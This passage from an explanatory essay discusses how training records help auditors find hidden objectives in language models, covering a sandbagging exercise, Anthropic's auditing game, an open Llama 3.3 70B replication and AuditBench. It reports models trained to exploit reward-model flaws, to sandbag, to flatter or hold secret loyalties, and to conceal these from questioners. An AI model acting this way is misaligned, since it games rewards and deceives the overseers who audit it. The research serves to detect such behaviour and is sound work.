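The records exist for far more models than outsiders can study. The language models that researchers most often use for such studies are the Pythia and OLMo families. Pythia's developers published the training text and its order along with the checkpoints, so anyone can find out which text a model had been trained on by a given step. The Allen Institute for AI publishes OLMo's data, code and intermediate checkpoints, and a group of Swiss institutions has done much the same for its Apertus models.

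Many models that people call "open" come with much less. Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen models have public weights, often including a base model, but their developers have not published the full training text or intermediate checkpoints. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google publish no weights, data or checkpoints for their leading models. They describe the training data in general terms, and most outsiders can only send prompts and read the answers.

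The UK government's AI Security Institute ran an exercise on *sandbagging*, which is when a model deliberately does worse on a test than it could. Training the model further on the tested task was effective at removing the sandbagging, but the Institute noted that outside testers cannot always train the models they test.

The models with the best training records are mostly smaller and less capable than the leading models, so findings about how they develop may not apply to closed models.

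### Four teams and a hidden objective

In 2025 Anthropic's researchers tested what investigators can discover with different kinds of access to a model. They trained a model to have a hidden objective, and four teams tried to find it. The model had learned about some fifty supposed flaws in reward models, such as giving recipes higher scores when they include chocolate, and it exploited them by behaving in ways that a reward model with those flaws would score highly. It had also learned not to admit this.

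Three teams had the model's weights and training data, and all three found the objective. They searched the data, got the model to behave in revealing ways, and used *sparse autoencoders*, tools that break a network's activations into recognisable features. The fourth team could only send prompts to the model and did not find the objective.

This is good evidence that access beyond prompting helps, but the successful teams had both weights and data, so the game doesn't show which kind of access made the difference. With four teams, skill and luck could also account for some of the result. No two teams differed only in access to earlier checkpoints, so the game can't show what checkpoints would have added.

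A later replication helps to separate these kinds of access. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, gave Llama 3.3 70B the same sort of objective in three stages:

1. They trained it on invented documents that describe 52 flaws of reward models.
2. They trained it to prefer answers that exploit those flaws. It also began to exploit flaws that they had left out of this stage.
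3. They trained it to resist attempts to make it reveal its objective.

They then tested the model after each stage. An automated interrogator, with another language model asking the questions, drew confessions from the model after either of the first two stages. After the third, the rate of confession fell almost to zero, even when the interrogator knew the secret. Asking the model to write the user's next message, or to complete a text about "the assistant" and its strange behaviour, also revealed the objective before the last stage and not after it. (In the original model, these two tricks had still worked in 1.2 and 11.4 per cent of attempts.)

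An investigator with each kind of record would therefore be in a very different position.

- *Training data.* The documents from the first stage describe the flaws in plain words, so a search of the text could find them. As with a planted trigger phrase, only tests of the model would show whether it acts on them.
- *An earlier checkpoint.* A copy of the model from before the last stage would talk about the objective when questioned. An investigator would still have to check that the finished model behaves in the same way.
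- *Final weights only.* Sheshadri and colleagues found a feature that was active when the model exploited a flaw and also when it read the documents about flaws. The same feature responds to chemistry and technology, and since they ran no game with human teams, they do not know whether it would have led anyone to the objective.

The value of the earlier checkpoint depends on how the developers trained the model. Here, the model learned concealment last, in a separate stage. If a model learned an objective and its concealment together, there might be no checkpoint with the objective but not the concealment. A real hidden objective also would not necessarily come from documents that spell it out. The experiment shows that records can make a hard search easy when researchers have arranged the training history conveniently.

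How a model learns a behaviour also affects how easily investigators find it in the final weights. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) planted 14 behaviours, such as flattery or secret loyalty to a country, in copies of Llama 3.3 70B. Some copies learned a behaviour from 40,000 documents describing it, and others from 3,000 conversations demonstrating it. Each copy then received one of two kinds of training against confessing the behaviour, for a total of 56 models. An AI agent investigated each model and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour.

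Using only ordinary conversation, the agent found the behaviour in 35.5 per cent of its attempts. Its best tool, which had another model write many openings for the target to complete, raised this to 58 per cent. With this tool, the agent succeeded in more than 80 per cent of attempts on models that had learned from documents. The gains were modest on models that had learned from conversations, and largely disappeared after the stronger training against confessing. Tools that use the target's internal activations helped with some models that had learned from documents, but none did as well overall as the best prompting tools.

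An investigator who knows how a model was trained can therefore choose better tools for examining its present state, which is a use of history in the weak sense. None of the 13 sets of tools in the study included the training data or an earlier checkpoint. The researchers have released the models and their training data, so others could give the data to some agents and withhold it from the rest.
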